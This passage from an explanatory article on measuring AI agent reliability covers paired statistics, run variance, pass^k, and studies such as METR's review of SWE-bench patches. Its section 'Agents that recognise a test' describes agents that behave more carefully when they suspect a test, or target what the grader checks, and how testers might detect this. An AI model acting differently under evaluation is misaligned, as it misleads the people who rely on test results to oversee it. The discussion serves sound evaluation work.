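Detecting a smaller gap takes many more tasks. If 26% of the pairs still disagreed, the tester would need about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, and about 800 for a gap of 5. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the agent coped with the change. An interval from −4 to 14 points, for example, includes a 14-point drop, which few shops would accept. To claim that an agent is robust, the tester has to decide in advance the largest drop that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition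 Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds in advance.

To compare the adaptability of two agents, the tester subtracts one agent's drop from the other's on each task and calculates an interval for the average difference. Separate intervals for each agent aren't enough, because one may exclude zero and the other include it even when the two drops are nearly equal. With seven agents there are 21 such comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance even if all seven were equally adaptable. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and corrects for multiple comparisons.

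### How much identical runs differ

Some pairs would disagree even if the shop did not change. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs of a coding agent that differ only in a simulated user who steps in after a failed first attempt, so the difference could not have affected the first attempts. Yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed on the first attempt in one run and failed in the other. If the refund agent were equally erratic, 11 or 12 of the 100 pairs would disagree without any alteration. These chance disagreements go in both directions about equally often, so they add little to the expected gap but widen its interval. With only one attempt per task in each version of the shop, the tester also can't conclude that the alteration caused all 22 failures, or that it helped with the other four tasks.

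Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models in two harnesses and at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. They ran each combination ten times, collecting 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation of a single run's score was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

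Setting the temperature to 0 should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly, but small numerical differences in the computation remain, and the spread between runs did not shrink. In one harness, the setting also lowered the success rate of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Small differences early in an attempt can decide the outcome. In two runs of a Django task at temperature 0, a model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

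The number of runs needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ between two agents, with 80% probability at the usual 5% level, is about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a run. At the median value of 1.5 points, a 2-point improvement requires about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point improvement about 36. One run is enough for 10 points.

These figures cover three non-frontier models on one benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the range is not universal. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the standard deviation for repeated tests of one agent was 4.5 on τ³-bench, 7.8 on OSWorld and 14.5 on Terminal-Bench, though each figure comes from only five measurements. Testers therefore need to measure the spread on their own tasks. The simplest way is to run the original tasks twice and analyse the two runs as if one were the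 altered version. The gap between the runs should be close to zero, and the share of tasks whose results differ shows how erratic the agent is.

### Why repeats are not extra tasks

Suppose the tester makes five attempts at each task in each shop. She has 500 pairs of attempts but still only 100 tasks, so using $n = 500$ in the paired formula would wrongly reduce the margin from ±9.4 to ±4.2 points. If the tasks happen to include unusually many that the alteration makes difficult, repeating them won't correct for that.

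The correct method is to average the five results for each task in each shop, take the difference, and calculate the standard error from the 100 differences. With $K$ attempts per version, its square is

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right).$$

$V_{\text{tasks}}$ describes how much the true drop varies from task to task, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the noise from single attempts. More attempts reduce only the noise. In the worked example, the two terms add up to about 0.23 for $K = 1$. If the refund agent is as erratic as the one in *WatchPoint*, $V_{\text{runs}}$ is about 0.115, because the variance of the difference between two runs of an unchanged task equals the share of tasks that flip. The margins are then as follows:

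| Design | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 pairs, one attempt per version | ±9.4 points |
| 100 pairs, five attempts per version | ±7.3 points |
| 100 pairs, unlimited attempts | ±6.6 points |
| 500 pairs, one attempt per version | ±4.2 points |

The mistaken calculation therefore implies more precision than any number of repeats could provide. Repeats are still worth running when new tasks are expensive to build, but the first few help most.

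Near-copies of a task cause the same problem, because twenty seeds of the kettle refund, or five alterations of it, are not independent tasks. Miller treats related items as a *cluster* and allows for the correlation within it. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for that correlation made the standard error about three times as large. For the shop, the tester can average over all variants of a task before comparing tasks.

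A tester can ignore the variation between tasks if she only wants to know about these 100 tasks, for instance when she checks whether last night's change to the harness broke anything. The calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues also ignores this variation, since every run used the same 500 tasks. It gives the number of runs needed to show that one agent is better than another on SWE-bench Verified, but doesn't show how either would do on other programming tasks.

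### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Repeated attempts also reveal something that a single run can't show, namely how an agent's successes are spread over the tasks. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent passes task $i$ in one attempt. Averaged over $N$ tasks,

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac1N\sum_i p_i,\qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac1N\sum_i \big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big],\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac1N\sum_i p_i^k.$$

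The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Two agents with an average success rate of 80% can differ greatly on both:

| How the successes are spread | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has an 80% success rate | 80% | 99% | 51% |
| Four fifths of the tasks always pass, the rest never | 80% | 80% | 80% |

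In the second case, the shop can find out which requests always fail and send them to a clerk. In the first, any request may go wrong. (The chance that three *different*, randomly chosen requests all succeed is 51% in both cases, so pass^3 does not measure that.)

With $m$ attempts per task, of which $c_i$ succeed, Bjarnason and colleagues use the estimates

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac1N\sum_i\left[1-\frac{\binom{m-c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}\right],\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac1N\sum_i\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

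For a task with four passes in five attempts, there are ten ways to choose three attempts, and four of them contain only passes. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 40%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

Real agents lie between the two extremes. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 below 1%. An agent's average can stay steady while its results on single tasks vary. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration five times, the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet the agent passed 15 of 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

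Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on the job. A high pass@k is useful if someone can tell which attempt succeeded and the failed ones do no harm, as when a programmer runs tests on several proposed bug fixes. A shop's refund agent can't issue a refund three times and keep the best attempt, so pass^k is more relevant there.

Calculating the gap for pass^k as well as pass@1 can show whether the alteration made the agent less reliable on every task or unable to do some of them. If an agent that always succeeds in the original shop succeeds 80% of the time on every task in the altered one, pass@1 falls by 20 points and pass^3 by 49. If the alteration instead makes a fifth of the tasks impossible for the agent and leaves the others unaffected, both fall by 20 points.

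### Absolute drops, relative drops and budgets

In the worked example, the agent's success rate fell by 18 points, or 22.5% of its original value (95% interval roughly 11% to 33%). The shop can use the absolute figure to estimate how many more of every hundred jobs will fail when altered. The relative figure is the share of its original performance that the agent lost.

Absolute and relative drops in success rate can rank agents differently. If agent A goes from 98% to 90% and agent B from 20% to 14%, A loses more points, but it keeps 92% of its original success rate and B keeps only 70%. Neither drop shows that A's failure rate has risen fivefold, from 2% to 10%, which may matter most to a shop that had stopped checking the refunds A handles.

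B's low starting rate also limits how many points it can lose, which is called a floor effect. The few tasks it passes may be easy ones that leave room for a detour. The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, where every agent passes nearly everything in both shops. The test then can't distinguish the agents, and the tester needs harder alterations.

A tester can also look only at the 80 tasks that the agent passed in the original shop, of which it passed 58 (72.5%) in the altered one. Some of the 80 passes were lucky, so at the flip rate from *WatchPoint*, the agent would pass only about 93% of those tasks in a second run in the unaltered shop. Comparing 72.5% with 93% rather than 100% avoids exaggerating the effect of the alterations.

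Equal budgets are fair only if they cover the extra steps that an altered task often takes. If most of the 22 additional failures happened because the agent ran out of budget, the tester should repeat both versions with a higher limit to see how much of the gap remains. A harness that makes five attempts internally and submits the best one should not be compared with another agent's single attempt. For DeepSWE-preview, perfect selection among five attempts would add 18.5 points. The tester can give both agents the same budget or report success at several budgets. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page plots accuracy against cost for this reason.

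### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 tasks from GAIA, where agents answer questions using web searches, files and code. The second was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remain after removing those with known errors. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls, and changed the format of data and tool interfaces.

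Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent can recognize when it is likely to fail) and safety. *Outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of $(2\hat p_i - 1)^2$, where $\hat p_i$ is the share of successful attempts at task $i$. It equals 1 if all attempts at each task have the same result and 0 if half the attempts at each task succeed. Robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the rate under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1.

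Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% across the models, overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. (An error in the preprint's formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the preprint's consistency figures are too low.) The most accurate model has a consistency of 0.85, which would result if one run in five differed from the rest on about 23% of tasks and all runs agreed on the others. Two models with an accuracy of about 50% have consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67, so accuracy alone does not determine consistency.

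Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. Part of this difference comes from how they built their reliability index. An agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent, and on GAIA the least accurate model (12.9%) ties for the highest outcome consistency (0.84). Robustness scores are also already close to 1, so they have little room to rise.

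A relative measure can make a weak agent look better than it is in the same way. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 20.5% and a robustness of 0.98, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. GPT-5.2 has an accuracy of 60.3% and a robustness of 0.92, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page. Haiku passed the equivalent of about five of the 26 tasks, so its ratio depends on very few successes.

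The alterations were mild, too. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so an agent would see an error in only about 2% of calls. The changes to the environment, such as new field names and date formats, would also rarely stop an agent's usual method from working, whereas AGNI selects changes that do. The high scores for these two kinds of robustness therefore don't contradict the large drops Singh and colleagues found. Rewording the instructions separated the models more clearly, with ratios from 0.76 to 0.96.

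### What a report should disclose

A reader can check a claimed drop only if the report includes at least the following:

- The exact versions of the model and the harness, the reasoning setting and the dates of the runs.
- The budget, the stopping rule, the cost per attempt, and how many attempts in each version reached a limit or were discarded.
- What the alteration was, how the tester selected the tasks, and how many independent tasks there are.
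- The number of attempts per task and version. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).
- Both success rates, the gap in points, the relative drop, and either the four counts or the number of passes for each task.
- A paired interval, with a statement of whether it applies to similar tasks or only to these.
- pass^k alongside pass@1, with the value of $k$. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports pass@3 and pass^3 from three runs, and gives standard deviations rather than confidence intervals because three runs are so few.
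- The result of running the original tasks against themselves.
- The grader's estimated error rates in both versions, since none of the intervals above allow for grading mistakes.

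## Judging whether the results will hold in real use

A confidence interval for the adaptation gap accounts for luck, but not for the difference between the altered shop and the real one. The tester chose the changes to the altered shop, and its customer is usually simulated. *Predictive validity* is how well test results forecast results outside the test. Tabassi and colleagues point out that psychology, medicine and political science already use the concept, and they list establishing it for agents as future research.

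Test scores can correctly predict how agents will rank in real use without predicting how often each will succeed, and vice versa. Suppose three refund agents pass 90%, 80% and 70% of the test tasks but handle only 60%, 50% and 40% of real requests correctly. The test ranking is right, but each score is 30 points too high. If the agents instead score 82%, 80% and 78% on the test and 78%, 80% and 82% in real use, each score is within four points of the real rate, but the ranking is reversed.

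### Three checks on a ranking

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a position paper led from IBM, define predictive validity by order alone, as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks used to rank them and their ranks on other tasks. They propose three checks:

1. *New scenarios.* Split a benchmark at random, keeping the mix of task types the same, and compare the ranks on the two parts. They consider a pass uninformative and a failure damning.
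2. *Another subset.* Rank the agents on all types of task but one, test them on the remaining type, and repeat for each type. A shop could rank agents on refunds and exchanges and see whether the order holds for warranty claims.
3. *Reworded or disturbed scenarios.* Rephrase the request, rename things in it, express dates differently or add irrelevant details. The right outcome must stay the same.

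None of these checks changes how the tools work, so a shop would still have to add versions that do, such as the one where refunds need a reason code.

The researchers also set conditions under which they would give up their position. For example, the rank correlation should be below 0.85 in at least two of the three checks. (It is 1 if both rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.) In place of the average score, they suggest ranking an agent $c$ by

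$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar Y_c - \beta\,\sigma_{Y_c,\text{OOD}} - \gamma\,\text{IQR}(Y_c),$$

where $\bar Y_c$ is its average score, $\sigma$ is how much its rank varies across the checks, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its scores on single tasks. They have not chosen the weights or settled on the formula. In its present form, it penalises an agent for rising in rank on new tasks as much as for falling. With one pass-or-fail attempt per task, the last term is also 0 for an agent that passes 80% of tasks and 1 for an agent that passes 70%.

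### The evidence from a competition

The paper includes no new controlled experiments. Its main evidence comes from a competition in which agents handled industrial maintenance tasks, described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026). In the planning track, teams could change how the agent planned but not how it carried out the plan. In the execution track, they could change only how it carried out the plan. Every team used the same language model. The public score came from 11 scenarios and the hidden score from 11 others, which involved types of equipment that the public ones did not.

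| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

Although 149 teams registered, only 11 had scores in both tracks. For execution, the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.45, so the data are consistent with either no correlation or a moderate positive one. Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* more cautiously calls the result suggestive. The upper end of its interval for planning is about 0.85, the threshold, so even that track does not clearly meet the condition.

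A low correlation may also come from noisy scores rather than from skills that fail to transfer. With 11 scenarios, a success rate of 55% has a standard error of about 15 points. The public leader in execution fell from 72.73 to 45.45, which is a drop from 8 scenarios to 5. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' true success rates on the two tests, the tester should expect to observe about

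$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho\,\sqrt{R_1R_2},$$

where $R$ is a test's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between agents. Suppose the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and each score has an error of 15. Then $R = 100/(100+225) \approx 0.31$ for both tests, and the expected correlation is only 0.31 even if skill transfers perfectly. The error would be smaller if all teams found the same scenarios hard. A tester who wants to know whether ranks transfer should therefore first check whether they hold when the same agents repeat the same kind of task.

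The official ranking also depended on how the organisers combined the scores. One component was on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect on the total despite its nominal weight of 10%. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the first two teams. The official winner came first in only 44% of 80 combinations of scale and track weights.

### Ranks and accuracy in image classification

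*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites an older result on image classifiers as evidence that "ranks fall under modest distributional shift". The original study found that accuracy fell and the ranks held. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two famous benchmarks by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. On the new ImageNet images, accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower, but followed the old accuracy closely:

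$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%.$$

A model with 80% accuracy on the old images would get about 69% on the new ones. The top model on the old images fell to third on the new ones, and the fourth-place model rose to first. However, these two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old images, and they tied at 72.2% on the new ones. AlexNet, a much weaker model, stayed in 64th place.

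Later, more accurate models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did, although researchers had tuned models on the old images for almost a decade, which could have inflated the later models' scores most. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to the new images being somewhat harder. Reusing the old images had thus inflated scores less than one might expect. An agent benchmark may become unreliable sooner, because an agent can look up a published solution during the test.

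Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and larger changes. For satellite images, accuracy on earlier years explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on later years, measured on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. But on tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can make the correlation negative.

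In image classification, models therefore usually kept their ranks when accuracy fell, but not under every kind of change. These models also ranged from very weak to very strong, which raises the correlation, and none had to act on the results of its own earlier answers. The driving planners did, and their offline and closed-loop scores were negatively correlated. For agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites an analysis by Bandel and colleagues that found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six benchmarks, but these correlations don't measure how well any benchmark predicts results in real use.

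### Patches that pass the tests

A more direct check is to have the people who normally judge such work review the agent's successes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

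The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections of the models' work must therefore reflect differences of opinion between maintainers. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the scores from the automatic tests (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

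The reasons ranged from poor style to failure to fix the reported problem. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. A buyer who saw only the test scores would have thought the two were about equal.

The models might have satisfied the maintainers if they could have revised their patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after the first review. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks. If they recognised some of the old human patches, the 68% and the adjusted gap may both be too high. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly over time than test scores did, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the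 analysis included only models that had been the best at their release.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on paid freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 projects from 23 fields, which together were worth over \$140,000 and took professionals more than 6,000 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people then compare its result with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the agent's work is judged at least as good.

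*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In the 10 November ranking given by *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), a Dutch news report, Claude Fable 5.2 had 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%. The last two differ by one project. Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be luck, although with 240 projects its rate has a margin of error of about six points either way.

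The rise since 2025 may not come entirely from better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also used a stronger harness for its July results, in which a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it. Each project had a budget of \$50, or \$150 for Fable 5.

The same report has the clearest example of a measure that predicts order but not level. The researchers built an automatic judge and set its threshold so that it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, which averaged 3.3%. They then applied it to two newer models:

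| Model | Human judges | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models agreed well with the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.90, but the judge overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. The judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right program to notice, and agents still lack the skill to operate such programs. A correction that works for one generation of agents can therefore fail for the next.

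The projects were real, but redoing them for a test isn't the same as working for a client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to correlate with practical usefulness, but think its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that an agent could take over a whole job. The agent has no client to question, and none of the projects run for months.

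Epoch AI has come closer to a field trial by giving models work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the points on a list of criteria, which doesn't mean that they finished 65% of the tasks acceptably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities. This evidence comes from one organisation that judged the work by its own standards. Because Epoch only tested the models on tasks, the evidence can't show what would happen if colleagues relied on the models' work.

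### Agents that recognise a test

All of these comparisons assume that the agent would behave the same way in real work. But an agent may notice that a shop is simulated because the customers have invented names, only one of them ever writes, and the instructions set a limit of 40 tool calls. If the agent has learned in training that tests reward caution, it may ask for the customer's agreement more reliably in the test than in the real shop. It may also look for whatever the grader checks. An agent that believes no real money is at stake may instead be more careless in the test.

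Let $w$ be the share of test tasks that the agent takes for a test, and let $S_{\text{rec}}$ and $S_{\text{unrec}}$ be its success rates when it does and does not. If it never mistakes a real request for a test, the test overstates its success in use by

$$w\,(S_{\text{rec}} - S_{\text{unrec}}).$$

For example, suppose an agent obtains the customer's agreement in 99% of the tasks it recognises as tests and 90% of the others, and it recognises 80% of them. The tester will measure 97.2%, but the rate in real use will be 90%. Some of this error cancels when the tester compares an original shop with an altered one, provided the agent recognises both equally often. But an artificial obstacle, such as an everyday command that suddenly stops working, might reveal the test.

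Gemini 3's unprompted use of the ARC colour numbers and the Hugging Face attackers' interest in their scorer suggest this concern is plausible, but neither case gives an estimate of $w$ or the difference in behaviour.

Each way of measuring whether an agent suspects it is being tested has a weakness. A tester can ask a model whether a record comes from a test, but a model that answers correctly may not have considered the question while it was working. A tester can also search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses suspicions the agent never writes down, and developers may not show outsiders the full reasoning. A remark also doesn't prove that the suspicion changed what the agent did.

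A more informative check is to run the same tasks with and without the signs that reveal a test, and compare the agent's actions. For example, the tester can replace obviously invented names with plausible ones and fill the inbox with other customers' messages. These details can also make the task harder, so people should do both versions to show whether the difficulty changed. If the agent behaves the same way in both, the result applies only to the signs the tester thought to remove. To look for effects from other signs, the tester can compare the agent's conduct in the test with its conduct on similar requests in actual use.

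### Introducing the agent in stages

Tabassi and colleagues recommend controlled pilots, monitored trials with real users and continued monitoring. For a refund agent, these could take the following form:

1. *Write down the forecast.* Before the first real request, the tester records the expected success rate for each type of request, with an interval, and the expected share of each type. She also fixes the definition of success and the results that would stop the trial.
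2. *Let the agent work alongside a clerk.* It receives real requests and a copy of the records, while a clerk does the actual work. This risks no money, but the customer answers the clerk's questions and not the agent's, so it has the weakness of an offline driving test.
3. *Require approval.* The agent now talks to customers, but a clerk approves each refund before it goes out. Clerks may approve too readily, so a second clerk decides a random sample without seeing the agent's proposal.
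4. *Allow a few refunds without approval.* The software assigns 5% of requests to the agent at random, with a limit of \$50 per refund. If the clerks chose the requests, they might pass on the easy ones. The other 95% show how well clerks do on the same mix.
5. *Expand in steps.* Each step should last long enough for complaints to arrive. If 300 refunds contain no error, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A new model version, a new harness or a major software update sends the agent back to an earlier stage.

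The random checks continue after the last step because customers and software keep changing. The tester should also record each request where a change in the shop made the agent's usual method fail. These records let her estimate $q$, the share of jobs with disruptive changes, which she needs to turn an adaptation gap into a forecast.

### Comparing the forecast with the result

Suppose the tester ran 100 test tasks of each of three types, and then observed 500 real requests. The numbers are invented.

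| Type of request | Expected share | Expected success | Observed share | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refund | 70% | 95% | 50% | 94% |
| Order unclear | 20% | 80% | 30% | 78% |
| Must be refused | 10% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| **All requests** | | **89.5%** | | **82.4%** |

The forecast was 7.1 points too high. Allowing for chance in both the test and the trial, the margin is about ±4.8 points, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. With $w_j$ and $s_j$ for the expected share and success rate of type $j$, and $w'_j$ and $s'_j$ for the observed ones, the error splits into two parts:

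$$\sum_j w'_js'_j - \sum_j w_js_j = \underbrace{\sum_j (w'_j - w_j)\,s_j}_{-4.0} + \underbrace{\sum_j w'_j\,(s'_j - s_j)}_{-3.1}.$$

The first part, 4.0 points, comes from customers making a larger share of difficult requests than the tester had assumed. She can correct this by changing the weights, without building new tasks. The other 3.1 points come from lower success on the same types of request, and refusals account for 2.0 of those points. Real customers may argue more persistently than the simulated one.

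This last finding is uncertain because the trial contained only 100 requests that the agent should have refused, so the ten-point shortfall has a margin of error of about ±13 points. Before rewriting the simulated customer, the tester should collect more of these requests and check that the clerks who judged them used the same definition of success as the grader.

A shop that uses only one agent can't calculate a rank correlation between agents, but it can compare forecasts with results for each type of request and each later update. If the forecasts for ten updates are too high by similar amounts, the tester can lower the next forecast by about that much. She should still check the lowered forecast against new results, because a correction based on past updates will fit those updates even if it doesn't fit later ones, just as the automatic judge of freelance work matched the models its developers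 had used to calibrate it.
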